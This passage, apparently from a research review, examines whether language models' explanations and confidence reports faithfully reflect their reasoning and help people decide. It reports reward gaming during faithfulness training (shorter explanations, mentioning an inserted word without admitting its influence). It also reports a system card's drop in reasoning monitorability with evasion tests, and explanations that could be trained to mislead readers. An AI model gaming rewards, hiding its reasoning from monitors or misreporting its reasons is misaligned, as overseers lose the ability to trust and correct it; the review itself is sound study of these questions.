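Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to information about themselves. A model's own explanations consistently helped observers predict its behaviour better than another model's explanations did, by a margin too large to be chance. But observers could have got 88 to 95 percent of the benefit from the explanations of a model that knew nothing about the one they were predicting. Since observers without explanations were wrong a little under 30 percent of the time, the margin amounts to roughly one more correct prediction in every 100 cases, or less.

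Each outside model explained its own answer, not the other model's, and had not seen how the other model decided earlier cases. An outside model that had studied a few hundred of those decisions might have detected that GPT-5.2 gives a lot of weight to length of service. The outside models also came from different families, so the objection that Song, Mahowald and Hu raised to earlier tests applies here too. A closely related model's explanations might have done as well as the model's own.

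Some of the lead may come from models reading their own reasoning traces instead of introspecting. When a model that reasons before it answers writes its explanation, it can draw on its trace, which an outsider never sees. The Gemma 3 models, which write no such traces, had the smallest lead, at only 0.8 points with all the models in each family included. But the lead can't depend entirely on traces. With extra reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still did 3.4 points better with its own explanations than with GPT-5.2's, and GPT-5.2 did 8.9 points better with its own than with Claude's.

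Even a real lead doesn't require a model to examine how it made a particular decision. If GPT-5.2 treats short service as a warning sign, that opinion can shape both its explanation for one employee and its prediction for the next. The explanation is informative about GPT-5.2 in particular, and may even be grounded, but the model could have written it without any information about what determined the first decision.

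This result modestly supports the proposal that models can justify their decisions by introspection. It gives a hospital some reason to prefer a model's own explanation to another model's, but most of the explanation's predictive value comes from knowledge that capable models share. Self-knowledge would be most valuable where a model has unusual priorities, which ordinary medical records and census data seldom reveal. Plunkett and colleagues test this more directly by giving models random preferences.

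### What an average leaves out

A model's explanations can be useful on average without each one being reliable. GPT-5.2's explanations raised the observers' accuracy to 82 percent, so the observers were still wrong in 18 of every 100 predictions. A company may accept that error rate when forecasting how a model will treat thousands of applicants, but a doctor treating one patient cannot tell from the text whether the explanation is one of the good ones.

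A model's stated confidence helps a little in judging how useful its explanation is. When models called their confidence high, their explanations improved predictions of their behaviour by 11.9 percentage points, compared with 4.5 when they called it low. However, their high-confidence answers were right 57.3 percent of the time, and their rarer low-confidence answers 67.8 percent. At least with these models and datasets, a doctor would be wrong to take high confidence as a sign that a diagnosis is correct.

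An explanation can also support good predictions while naming the wrong cause. If a bank's model relies on postcodes but gives income as its reason, a reader who believes it will still usually predict its decisions correctly if richer and poorer applicants live in different places. The reader will be wrong about a well-paid applicant who lives in a poorer area.

A counterfactual also cannot expose a factor that stays the same in both versions, such as a colleague's remark that appears in every message. Mayne and colleagues accept that their measure may not provide enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. They also note that the models they tested had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, so the results might not carry over to a model that has one.

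### Hint tests on stronger models

Despite these limits, Mayne and colleagues argue that prediction is a better test than hints for strong models. A hint test can score an explanation only if the hint changes the model's answer. As models improve, misleading hints change their answers less often, so the test has fewer cases to score. Tests that look for errors in a model's reasoning also run short of cases as errors become rare. Mayne and colleagues call this the *vanishing signal problem*. Ignoring hints makes a model more robust, but does not necessarily make its explanations more faithful.

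Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the document published with the model, that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Testing whether explanations predict behaviour avoids the problem because even a perfect diagnostic model has to change its answer when the patient's condition changes in a way that affects the diagnosis.

Hints still give a signal, though a weaker one than before. Five of Young's six kinds of hint still changed enough answers to measure. Recent Claude models also switch to hinted answers, although less often when the hint is wrong. Researchers can get more cases of switching by using harder questions, on which a model is less sure of its own answer.

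OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra covers a related property, *monitorability*, which is how well someone reading a model's reasoning can detect what the model is doing. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as describing a "substantial decrease" from earlier models. OpenAI says its evidence that the model could evade monitoring comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to do so.

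Monitorability and faithfulness are different properties. A trace might reveal that a model is about to delete a patient's file but give a false reason for it. A monitor could still stop the deletion, but a doctor who wanted to know why the model had tried it would be misled. Conversely, a model might explain its diagnoses faithfully in ordinary use and still be able to hide its reasoning when told to.

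### Teaching a model to mention what changed its answer

Explanations tend to become more useful in the later stages of ordinary training. Mayne and colleagues tested successive versions of OLMo 3 and found that the normalized gain stayed flat or fell while the model learned to predict text. The gain generally rose when the model was then trained to act as an assistant and to solve mathematics and coding problems, reaching 34.3 percent in the last version of the largest model.

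Cheah and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B directly for faithfulness. They began by making small additions to multiple-choice questions. In one example, the model is asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and it answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. If the question says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model might instead answer that Jordan wants to take credit. A faithful explanation should then mention the secrecy.

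Some additions were single words chosen at random, such as "smilingly". Others were opinions favouring a wrong answer, attributed to the user or to someone like a friend, colleague or teacher. The addition had changed the model's answer in half of the cases.

The researchers first used supervised training, which shows a model the correct responses. The model had to answer yes or no to whether an addition had changed its decision. In the best case, the correlation between its answers and the truth rose from about zero to above 0.66. The paper's text and tables are inconsistent about which figures belong to which kind of addition, but both show that the models improved a great deal on familiar tasks. On two tasks kept out of the training, no trained model's correlation exceeded 0.14.

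When Cheah and colleagues asked these models to explain their answers, the models still tended to leave out the addition or write that it had not affected the decision. Their training had taught them to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, but not to use that information in an explanation.

The researchers then tried *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces many outputs and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. For each question, the model wrote 16 explanations. An explanation earned the reward if it mentioned an addition that had changed the answer, or left out an addition that hadn't changed it. The table shows the Phi-CCT scores for models trained and tested on the same kind of addition.

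| Model and addition | Before training | After training, familiar tasks | After training, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, opinions | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.246 |
| Qwen3-8B, opinions | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.691 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, random words | 0.048 | 0.536 | 0.070 |
| Qwen3-8B, random words | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.093 |

The models learned to disclose influences on the kinds of question they had practised. On new tasks, only Qwen3-8B kept a high score, and only for opinions. Cheah and colleagues call these results good generalization, which fits that one case much better than the other three.

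Transfer from one kind of addition to the other was weaker still. The best result was 0.178, for Llama on familiar tasks. In the text, Cheah and colleagues say this model was trained on random words and then tested on disclosing opinions, which they take as a hint that it learned an abstract rule connecting influence with disclosure. But in their table, the 0.178 is for a model trained on opinions and tested on disclosing random words. For transfer from random words to opinions, the table lists 0.057, barely above the untrained model's 0.038.

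Cheah and colleagues checked whether the models had found ways to earn the reward without explaining better. Explanations became shorter, especially those that mentioned no addition, and a shorter explanation is less likely to mention one by mistake. The models did not start copying large parts of the question.

Their method has a weakness, which they acknowledge. Before training, they recorded which additions changed the model's answers, and they did not check again as the model changed. If the teacher's opinion swayed the original model on some question, but the trained model would give the same answer without it, the reward still encourages the trained model to mention the teacher. It then learns to describe the original model's decisions instead of its own. Its decisions might also shift to match the old records, which would raise the score without improving disclosure. The paper isn't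 consistent about whether the final scores use the original model's decisions or the trained model's.

An explanation can also mention the added word or phrase without admitting that it affected the answer, and the software only checks for the mention. In one example, the model had to predict what Remy, who is in a hurry to give directions, will want to do next. The researchers inserted the odd word "tutorially" into one of the options, and the model moved away from that option. After training, its explanation was that Remy would not worry about organising the directions "in a tutorially fashion". This earned the reward, but a reader would not learn from it that the word had changed the answer.

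### Practice with one-word explanations

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) used shorter explanations in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, so there was less doubt about what a model was claiming. They had two sizes of Tulu 2, an older open model, judge whether social media posts were positive or negative, how two sentences were logically related, and what news headlines were about.

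To find the right explanation for each answer, they hid one word of the input at a time and measured how much this lowered the probability of that answer:

influence of a word = P(answer | full text) − P(answer | text without the word)

If the model calls "I hate waking up early" negative with a probability of 0.95, and this drops to 0.40 when "hate" is hidden, the word's influence is 0.55. The researchers treated the word with the largest influence as the correct explanation. They trained models to give it in one of three ways: naming the word, repeating the text with the word blanked out, or replacing the word to reverse the verdict, as in "I love waking up early".

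The researchers then made the change that each explanation implied and counted how often the model's answer changed. For the larger model on social media posts, training on explanations raised the share of answers that changed from 14 to 26 percent when the model named the word, from 11 to 20 percent when it blanked the word out, and from 30 to 60 percent when it replaced the word. Training on correct verdicts instead did not produce this improvement, so the gain did not come from practice at the task. In a few other combinations of model, task and format, training on explanations made them less faithful.

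These percentages look low partly because removing one word often isn't enough to change a verdict. Even the explanations used for training, which came from measuring the model's own behaviour, passed the test only about 30 percent of the time for named words, so 26 percent is close to the best the larger model could have learned from them.

The improvement carried over to other formats, so a model trained only to name words also became better at blanking them out and replacing them. It carried over less to new tasks, and reliably only for naming words. After training on social media posts, the larger model's score rose by 7.2 percentage points on sentence pairs and by 4.4 on headlines.

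Doi and colleagues found that the model had not memorised one list of words, since it named words like "hate" and "not" for social media posts but "Iraq" and "Google" for headlines. But anyone asked which word shows that a headline is about technology would pick "Google" too. The researchers did not test whether an outsider could name the decisive words as well as the models did, so the models may have learned to spot words that usually matter without learning anything about themselves.

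OpenAI has worked on training models to be honest through "confessions". Mayne and colleagues list this work among recent evidence that fine-tuning can teach models to describe internal information more accurately, and suggest that such training may also make explanations more faithful. Rewarding honesty could help when a model has the information but withholds it, as the models in the Einstein experiment seem to have done. It is less obvious how it would help a model explain how it did a sum, if the network has no usable record of how it added the numbers.

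### Self-knowledge or a habit

A model that mentions a teacher's opinion in the right cases may be following a simple rule. In Cheah and colleagues' reinforcement learning, the model sees the question, the opinion and its own answer before it writes the explanation. The opinion always favours a wrong option, so it probably changed the answer if the two agree and probably didn't if they differ. An outsider could apply this rule without knowing anything about the model.

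Such a rule could earn a high score. Suppose a teacher's opinion changed the answer in 50 of 100 cases, and in 45 of those the model ended up agreeing with the teacher. In the other 50 cases, the model agreed with the teacher 10 times, because it would have made the same mistake anyway. If it mentions the teacher whenever they agree, its score is:

Phi-CCT = (45 × 40 − 5 × 10) / √(50 × 50 × 55 × 45) ≈ 0.70

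The numbers are invented, but the result is close to Qwen3-8B's 0.691. The rule would also account for two other findings, because it works equally well on new questions and is useless for random words, which don't recommend an answer. It fits less well with Llama's low score for opinions on new tasks. Li and colleagues' results also suggest that such reports can draw on more than this rule, since their trained model predicted the effect of hints on itself better than another model did, though the two models were not closely related.

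A good experiment would separate how suspicious a factor looks from whether it changes the answer. Suppose researchers have trained a diagnostic model to disclose influences like a senior colleague's remark. They then fine-tune its decisions, without any further practice in explaining them, so that it ignores the colleague but gives great weight to something that looks innocent, such as whether the record lists the cholesterol before the blood pressure. Habit and self-knowledge now lead to different explanations:

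| | Model with a habit | Model with self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague's remark, which no longer matters | Mentions it | Leaves it out |
| Order of the readings, which now matters | Leaves it out | Mentions it |

The researchers would have to measure each factor's influence on the fine-tuned model by running every record many times with and without that factor. They would also give an outsider the same training in explanation and show it the same records and answers. If the outsider knew as well as the model when to mention a factor, the training would have taught both what usually sways a model. Guo and colleagues have shown that a trained model's explanations can follow changes in its own behaviour, but they asked about cues they had chosen in advance. Here, the model would have to mention the order of the readings unprompted.

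A habit would still be of some use to a doctor. An explanation that mentions the colleague's remark reminds the doctor to delete it and run the record again, whether or not the model knows what effect the remark had. But the doctor would get no reminder to check the order of the readings, and would have no reason to suspect that it had affected the answer.

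## Whether people decide better with a model's explanations and stated confidence

When a model answers NO and gives its reasons and confidence, the doctor still has to decide whether to send the patient home. The proposal that models could justify their decisions by introspection assumes that the reasons and confidence improve such decisions. Researchers test this by showing some people only the model's answer and others an explanation or a confidence figure as well, then comparing how often each group is right.

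### Accepting the right answers and rejecting the wrong ones

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on appropriate reliance. It distinguishes over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) from under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). A doctor who accepts every answer from a very accurate model will rarely be wrong, but this is only compliance, because the doctor would accept the model's errors just as readily.

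Suppose a model is right in a share p of cases. The person accepts its right answers at a rate a and replaces its wrong answers with right ones at a rate r. Then:

team accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

If a model is right 60 percent of the time, a doctor who accepts 90 percent of its right answers and corrects 30 percent of its errors will be right in 66 percent of cases. A doctor who accepts 80 percent of its right answers and corrects 20 percent of its errors will be right in 56 percent, which is worse than accepting every answer.

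*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) sets *complementary performance* as the standard, meaning that the team does better than either the person or the model alone. Most earlier studies had found that explanations helped, but usually with models that were much more accurate than the people using them. People can then improve a great deal just by following the model. To do better than the model, they have to gain more from correcting its errors than they lose from rejecting its right answers.

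Many studies have asked people how much they trust a system, which measures their attitude rather than whether they rely on it. People may trust a system because it agrees with them, or rely on one they distrust because they have no alternative. A high rating doesn't show which answers a person accepted. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, describe two experiments by Buçinca and colleagues that illustrate the problem. In one, people's trust and preferences did not predict how well they performed. In the other, people gave the least favourable ratings to the design that helped them most.

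Agreement with a model is an imperfect measure of reliance on it, since a person might have given the same answer without help. Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis review therefore ask people for an answer before showing them the model's advice. Interventions such as explanations improved appropriate reliance in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so they provide little evidence about doctors.

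### Visual puzzles and logic questions

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 master's students work out the missing panel in grids of shapes. The students first answered alone, then could change their answer after seeing the AI's, and again after seeing an explanation. In one half of the experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet provided the answer and a short written explanation. In the other half, a specialised network provided the answer, and a heatmap showed which parts of the images had influenced it. The table combines the two halves.

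| Stage | Accuracy | Students' confidence, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made the students more accurate. The explanation then raised their confidence but not their accuracy. When the AI was wrong, and a good explanation might have exposed the error, their accuracy was 33.7 percent both before and after the explanation. The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a modest benefit.

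A second experiment used ten harder puzzles, chosen so that the AI was right on six. Twenty students who worked alone got 24.6 percent right. Four other groups of 20 saw the AI's answer, by itself or with a written explanation, a heatmap or the probability of each option. They got between 53.5 and 60.5 percent right, and the differences between these groups could be due to chance.

Students who read Claude's explanations accepted 84.2 percent of its right answers but corrected only 16.2 percent of its errors. By the formula above, their accuracy was 57 percent, clearly higher than that of a person working alone but slightly lower than the AI's own 60 percent. To match the AI, they would have had to correct about 24 percent of its errors.

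Explanations helped much more with logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Eighty students in four groups saw answers from ChatGPT-5, which were again right on six questions out of ten.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy | Trust, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% | not asked |
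| The model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% | 4.45 |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% | 3.80 |
| The probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% | 4.00 |

Only the students who read the model's explanations did better than the model alone. They accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its errors, as appropriate reliance requires, but they still failed to correct more than half of the errors. The experiment had no group without AI help, so it cannot show that they did better than students working alone. The evidence that they corrected more errors is also less secure than the evidence that they were more accurate, because the paper gives identical test statistics for both, which looks like a copying mistake.

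Students gave the probabilities a slightly higher average trust rating than the expert's explanations, although they did worse with the probabilities.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations work better for written questions. A reader can compare each step of an LSAT explanation with the passage, but has to translate a sentence about shapes back into a picture. This fits the view that explanations are useful as arguments people can check. But the two tasks also used different models, and Claude had such trouble counting shapes that the researchers sometimes supplied the numbers, so better explanations might have helped with the puzzles too.

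### Judging answers that people cannot check

People often ask a model about things they can't verify. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) recreated this situation with mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow the explanations but could seldom solve the problems. Each participant judged whether the model's answers to eight problems were correct, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Four of the eight answers were right.

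Each of five groups of 25 people saw DeepSeek-R1's answers in a different form: alone, with the full reasoning trace, with a summary of the trace, with a one-sided explanation of why the answer was correct, or with arguments for and against the answer.

The paper reports the share of right answers that people accepted and the share of all judgements that were correct. Since half of the answers were wrong, these two figures also determine how often people accepted a wrong answer:

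wrong answers accepted = 1 + right answers accepted − 2 × accuracy

For the answer alone, this gives 1 + 0.609 − 2 × 0.538 = 0.533, or about 53 percent. The last column of the table shows the researchers' own measure, *false trust*, the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| Shown to participants | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 61% | 53% | 47% |
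| With reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 42% |
| With summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 44% |
| With one-sided explanation | 75% | 58% | 44% |
| With arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 41% |

People accepted the most wrong answers when they read a one-sided explanation, but false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest when they saw only the answer. The two results differ because people who read one-sided explanations also accepted more right answers. Out of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the group that saw only the answer would accept 61 right and 53 wrong ones, so 47 percent of the answers it accepted would be wrong. The group with one-sided explanations would accept 75 right and 58 wrong ones, so 44 percent would be wrong.

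The share of wrong answers accepted measures how likely a doctor is to miss a mistake the model has made about a patient, while false trust measures how likely an answer is to be wrong once the doctor has accepted it.

In a study by Palod and colleagues, every kind of explanation seems to have given people some information about whether an answer was right. A simple measure of how well people told right answers from wrong ones is the share of right answers they accepted minus the share of wrong answers they accepted. The difference was 8 percentage points with the answer alone, 17 with a one-sided explanation, and 21 with either the trace or arguments for and against the answer. These figures don't fully support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments for and against help people tell right answers from wrong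 ones.

The advantage of arguments on both sides is that they led people to reject more wrong answers, though those people also rejected more right ones than readers of the trace did. That would be worthwhile for a doctor who might otherwise send a patient with heart disease home. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference between 53 and 47 percent is about six judgements, and the researchers report no test of whether chance could explain it. A second table in the paper gives slightly different rates, 54.2 percent for the answer alone and 54.0 percent for the trace, so the order of those two isn't meaningful.

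### Following the model more often

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues ran a larger experiment in which 320 people predicted incomes from census records or whether a student would pass a course. GPT-4o gave a prediction, and some participants also read its explanation, which was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. The researchers had predicted that accuracy would fall as persuasiveness rose.

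Accuracy did not differ measurably between the groups, but people followed the model more often when they read a neutral explanation than when they saw only its prediction. Somewhat persuasive explanations may have had a similar effect. Extreme ones had less effect, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

GPT-4o was right roughly 70 percent of the time, so following it more often should normally have raised accuracy. In a task with only two options, the change in accuracy is:

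change = p × (rise in right answers accepted) − (1 − p) × (rise in wrong answers accepted)

With the model right 70% of the time (p = 0.7), the gains and losses cancel only if acceptance of wrong predictions rises more than twice as much as acceptance of right ones. The researchers found something like this in an unplanned analysis afterwards, where much of the additional reliance was on wrong predictions. That result needs confirmation, and they might also have missed a small improvement in accuracy.

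About 30 percent of the people who saw only the model's prediction did better than the model, compared with 31 percent of those who read a neutral explanation and 23 percent of those who read a persuasive one. These differences may be due to chance. The extremely persuasive explanations slowed people down, which would matter in an emergency department even if accuracy stayed the same.

### Explanations trained on their readers' decisions

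Shu and colleagues trained a model to help people make good decisions. Participants judged whether a person or an AI had written a short social media post. The explanations listed things to look for, such as "neatly balanced emotional contrasts", but gave no verdict. The researchers first collected 21,263 judgements from volunteers who read ordinary explanations by leading models. These volunteers were right 51.3 percent of the time, little better than guessing.

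The training had three steps:

1. The researchers trained a small program to predict, from a post and its explanation, how likely people were to answer "AI".
2. Qwen 3.6 wrote eight explanations for each new post, and the program estimated how likely each was to lead a reader to the correct answer.
3. Reinforcement learning made explanations with high estimates more probable. The reward was the logarithm of the estimate, so explanations that were very likely to mislead readers cost the most.

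In the final experiment, 1,277 people judged new posts. They were right 63.8 percent of the time with the trained explanations and 50.2 percent with the post alone. With five other kinds of explanation, including some trained on what readers preferred or on the model's own accuracy, accuracy was between 51.2 and 55.2 percent. In a second task, guessing American politicians' party from their speeches, accuracy rose similarly, from 50.7 to 61.7 percent.

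This is good evidence that training can make explanations more useful, and that pleasing readers is a different goal from helping them. Most of the advantage came from posts written by AI. Explanations from the other methods tended to mention signs of a human author whether a human or an AI wrote the post. After the training, 81.4 percent of the explanations for AI posts pointed to signs of AI, compared with less than 40 percent for every other method.

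The explanations may therefore have worked largely by hinting at a verdict. The experiment had no group that saw only the model's verdict, so it can't show that the explanations were more useful than a plain answer. The improved team may also be less accurate than a model alone. A language model that took the participants' place in the first stage, with the ordinary explanations, was right 76.4 percent of the time.

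The training also rewards a model for citing cues based on their effect on the reader, whether or not the model used those cues to recognise the post, so it doesn't encourage faithful explanations. Someone could reverse the reward and use the same method to steer readers towards wrong decisions.

### Whether faithfulness makes a difference

The studies by Cohen, Palod, Marusich, Shu and their colleagues measured what people did with explanations, but not whether the explanations were faithful. The written explanations in Cohen's and Marusich's studies came from the model that had given the answer, so they might contain some self-knowledge. Palod's one-sided and two-sided explanations came from another model, DeepSeek V3, so they could not have been introspective. Yet participants said in 83 percent of cases that the one-sided explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its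 answer, compared with 56.5 percent for the actual reasoning traces.

Older research has the same gap. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of experiments with users, found that most researchers did not thoroughly check beforehand whether their explanations were faithful. Such experiments might measure only a placebo effect, in which people benefit or feel better informed just because they received an explanation.

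Few experiments vary the faithfulness of explanations. Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, asked 99 people to imagine that they were reporters getting help with headlines from an AI assistant. For some responses, the researchers had told the model to give a false explanation. People trusted these responses as much as the others when they rated each one separately, which is how users normally see responses, but ranked them lower when they saw several together. The researchers did not check that the ordinary explanations were faithful, so the two kinds of explanation may have differed less in faithfulness than intended.

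*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) tested how 327 participants' trust in an automatic classifier depended on its accuracy and on how truthfully explanations represented it. Untruthful explanations reduced trust in a moderately accurate classifier, but truthful ones did not. Any explanation reduced trust in a highly accurate classifier.

Both experiments measured trust and related opinions, not the quality of decisions. Marusich and colleagues also cite an experiment by Danry and colleagues, in which deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. This is a warning about persuasion, but the explanations were deceptive about the news, not about how a model reached its verdict. So there is very little direct evidence on whether an explanation's faithfulness improves people's decisions.

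In principle, faithful explanations could help by making errors look different from correct answers. A doctor learns almost nothing from a convincing case for NO if the model can write one for nearly every patient, healthy or ill. Suppose instead that the model reports its real reasons, and that these look convincing for 95 percent of healthy patients but only 50 percent of ill ones. If the odds that the patient is healthy are again 3 to 1, a convincing case would raise them to 3 × 0.95 / 0.50, or 5.7 to 1, a probability of 85 percent. An unconvincing case would lower them to 3 × 0.05 / 0.50, or 0.3 to 1, a probability of 23 percent, which would give the doctor good reason to order another test.

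A faithful explanation helps readers catch a bad decision only if the reason for the decision looks bad to them. If the model misjudges the flat segment of an ECG for a reason that sounds like good cardiology, a faithful explanation will be as convincing as a false one.

Palod's published percentages let us roughly estimate how often answers were right when people found the explanation helpful and when they did not. For reasoning traces, the estimates are about 55 and 44 percent. They are 51 and 47 percent for one-sided explanations, and 53 and 43 percent for arguments on both sides. Finding a trace helpful was therefore only a weak sign that the answer was right, and finding a two-sided explanation helpful was nearly as good a sign, although another model had written those explanations. People also gave these ratings after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because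 they had already rejected the answer.

Readers also have to understand what a faithful text reveals. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) removed single sentences from reasoning traces for simple arithmetic problems and recorded which removals changed a later sentence. They then asked 80 people with university degrees to pick which of four sentences had changed the later one when removed. People were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

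The test may be harder than what a doctor needs to do. In the researchers' example, the influential sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step". Removing it changed how the model continued, but the sentence gives no reason for the answer. Still, people evidently can't tell from reading a trace which of its sentences influenced the next one.

A more direct experiment would keep the diagnoses the same and vary only the explanations. Some doctors would receive explanations that had correctly predicted the model's behaviour on altered records. Others would receive equally fluent explanations that had failed to do so, like those Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading. If both groups accepted the same right and wrong diagnoses, faithfulness would not matter for decisions about the patient, though it would still matter for predicting or auditing the model.

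### What a confidence figure has to do

The other half of the proposal is that models could tell people how sure they are. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) distinguishes calibration from *sensitivity*, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A doctor who uses a model's confidence to decide which answers to question needs that confidence to have high sensitivity.

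One common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. It groups answers by stated confidence, takes the difference between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages these differences by the size of the groups:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy in the group − confidence in the group|

A common measure of sensitivity is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 if confidence separates them perfectly and 0.5 if it is no better than a coin toss. Suppose two models each give 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones:

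| | Confidence in right answers | Confidence in wrong answers | Calibration error | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 95% | 85% | 0.37 | 1 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the doctor choose which answers to check. Model B is badly overconfident, but a doctor who knows how its stated confidence relates to its errors could find every error by checking the answers it marks as 85 percent certain.

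Real models fall between these extremes. Steyvers and Peters illustrate the measures with GPT-3.5, an older model that was overconfident and had a sensitivity of 0.78. They describe mixed evidence on whether models can recognise questions they are likely to get wrong, with some studies finding that they can't, including in medical reasoning. Larger models tend to do better on both measures.

The probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers usually separate right answers from wrong ones better than its stated confidence does. A model may therefore contain useful information about its uncertainty that is missing from its answers. Training can reduce this gap by rewarding the model when a listener correctly understands how certain it is. Ordinary training may widen it, because human raters tend to prefer answers without expressions of doubt. People rely heavily on such expressions,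 so leaving them out can make an answer seem more reliable than it is.

The evidence on whether confidence scores help people is mixed too. According to Palod and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues found that the scores brought people's trust closer to the system's accuracy but did not improve their decisions. Marusich and colleagues report that information about uncertainty improved decisions in their earlier work.

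Cohen's experiments suggest one reason for the difference. The probabilities shown with the visual puzzles were often spread over several options. Students who saw them corrected 37.5 percent of the AI's errors, more than any other group, although that lead may be due to chance. On the LSAT questions, ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. Students who saw its probabilities were right 47 percent of the time, about the same as those who saw only its answers.

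A model's confidence can also determine whether the model or the person makes the decision. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy on the puzzles would have been 69.5 percent if the AI's answer had counted whenever its top two probabilities were far enough apart, and the student's answer had counted otherwise. The AI's own accuracy was 60 percent, and students working alone reached 24.6 percent. Because the calculation used existing answers, a new experiment would have to confirm the result.

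A rule that sends a model's low-confidence cases to doctors works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. Mayne and colleagues tested models whose high-confidence answers were right less often than their low-confidence ones. With such a model, the rule would send doctors the cases the model was more likely to get right.

### Answering or passing the question on

A model could state a suitable level of confidence just by imitating how people talk about hard questions. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, therefore tested how models use their confidence. In the Delegate Game, a model either answers a difficult question or passes it to a teammate whose earlier results it has seen. The goal is to maximize the team's correct answers, so the model should pass on questions it is likely to get wrong.

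Ackerman first gave each model all the questions to find out which ones it could answer. He then measured how well its ability to answer a question predicted its choice in the game, after removing the influence of visible signs of difficulty such as the question's topic and length. A score of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Many of the 17 models scored above 0, but none scored higher than 0.3 on any of the four sets of questions.

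One reason for the low scores is that a model may be confident and wrong, and acting on that confidence does not help. Ackerman therefore also compared the choices with how evenly a model had spread its probabilities over the possible answers, a more direct sign of uncertainty. This relationship reached nearly 0.5 in the best model.

Visible signs of difficulty often predicted the models' choices at least as well as the models' own uncertainty did. Some of these signs misled the models. For example, several passed more often on factual questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at these questions.

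Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made its team more accurate than either member alone, by 5.4 percentage points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones. Some models failed partly because they tended not to delegate, even to a teammate who had made no mistakes. Newer models generally did better, but the latest ones tested date from August 2025, so current models may do better.

In a second game, Ackerman told models that their earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing them that answer, and asked for a different one. A model that could work out its earlier answer would avoid repeating it. The best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. On both sets of questions, three OpenAI models showed changes that random choice, deliberately implausible answers or added noise could not explain. Success in this game did not correlate with success at delegating,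 so anticipating an answer and judging whether it is right may be separate abilities.

### Calibration without introspection

A model can be well calibrated without any information about how it reached a particular answer. Suppose it has learned that it is right on 60 percent of heart records, and it states 60 percent confidence for each one. A statistician could give the same figure from the model's test results.

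High sensitivity doesn't require introspection either. The statistician might notice that the model makes more mistakes when a patient's test results conflict, and give its answers in those cases a lower probability of being right. A model that had learned the same rule would give useful confidence figures, but it would base them on the record rather than on its own processing. To show privileged access, the model's confidence would have to predict its errors better than an outsider could from the record and the model's past results. Ackerman's controls partly address this, but he acknowledges that the models may have used other signs of difficulty, or may have learned in training which subjects they are bad at.

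Poor calibration does not rule out introspection. Suppose something in the network strongly favours NO, and the model truthfully reports that it is 95 percent sure. If such answers are right only 60 percent of the time, the report accurately describes the model's internal state but overstates the chance that its answer about the patient is right. Training could improve the calibration by teaching the model to say "60 percent", without giving it any more access to its internal state.

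Even a grounded confidence report doesn't include the model's reasons. A doctor who learns that the model is only 60 percent sure knows to be careful, but doesn't know whether the doubt comes from the flat segment or the patient's age, and so can't tell which test to order. A model might also be highly confident in a NO because of the senior colleague's remark.

Self-assessment is hardest on cases unlike the training data, and Naphade and colleagues hope that introspection would keep confidence calibrated there. The idea makes sense because a model that has learned how often it is right about common heart conditions can't apply that figure to a rare one, while a signal from its current processing might still reveal that something is wrong. But the signal could also fail, because the network may process an unfamiliar record as if it were familiar.

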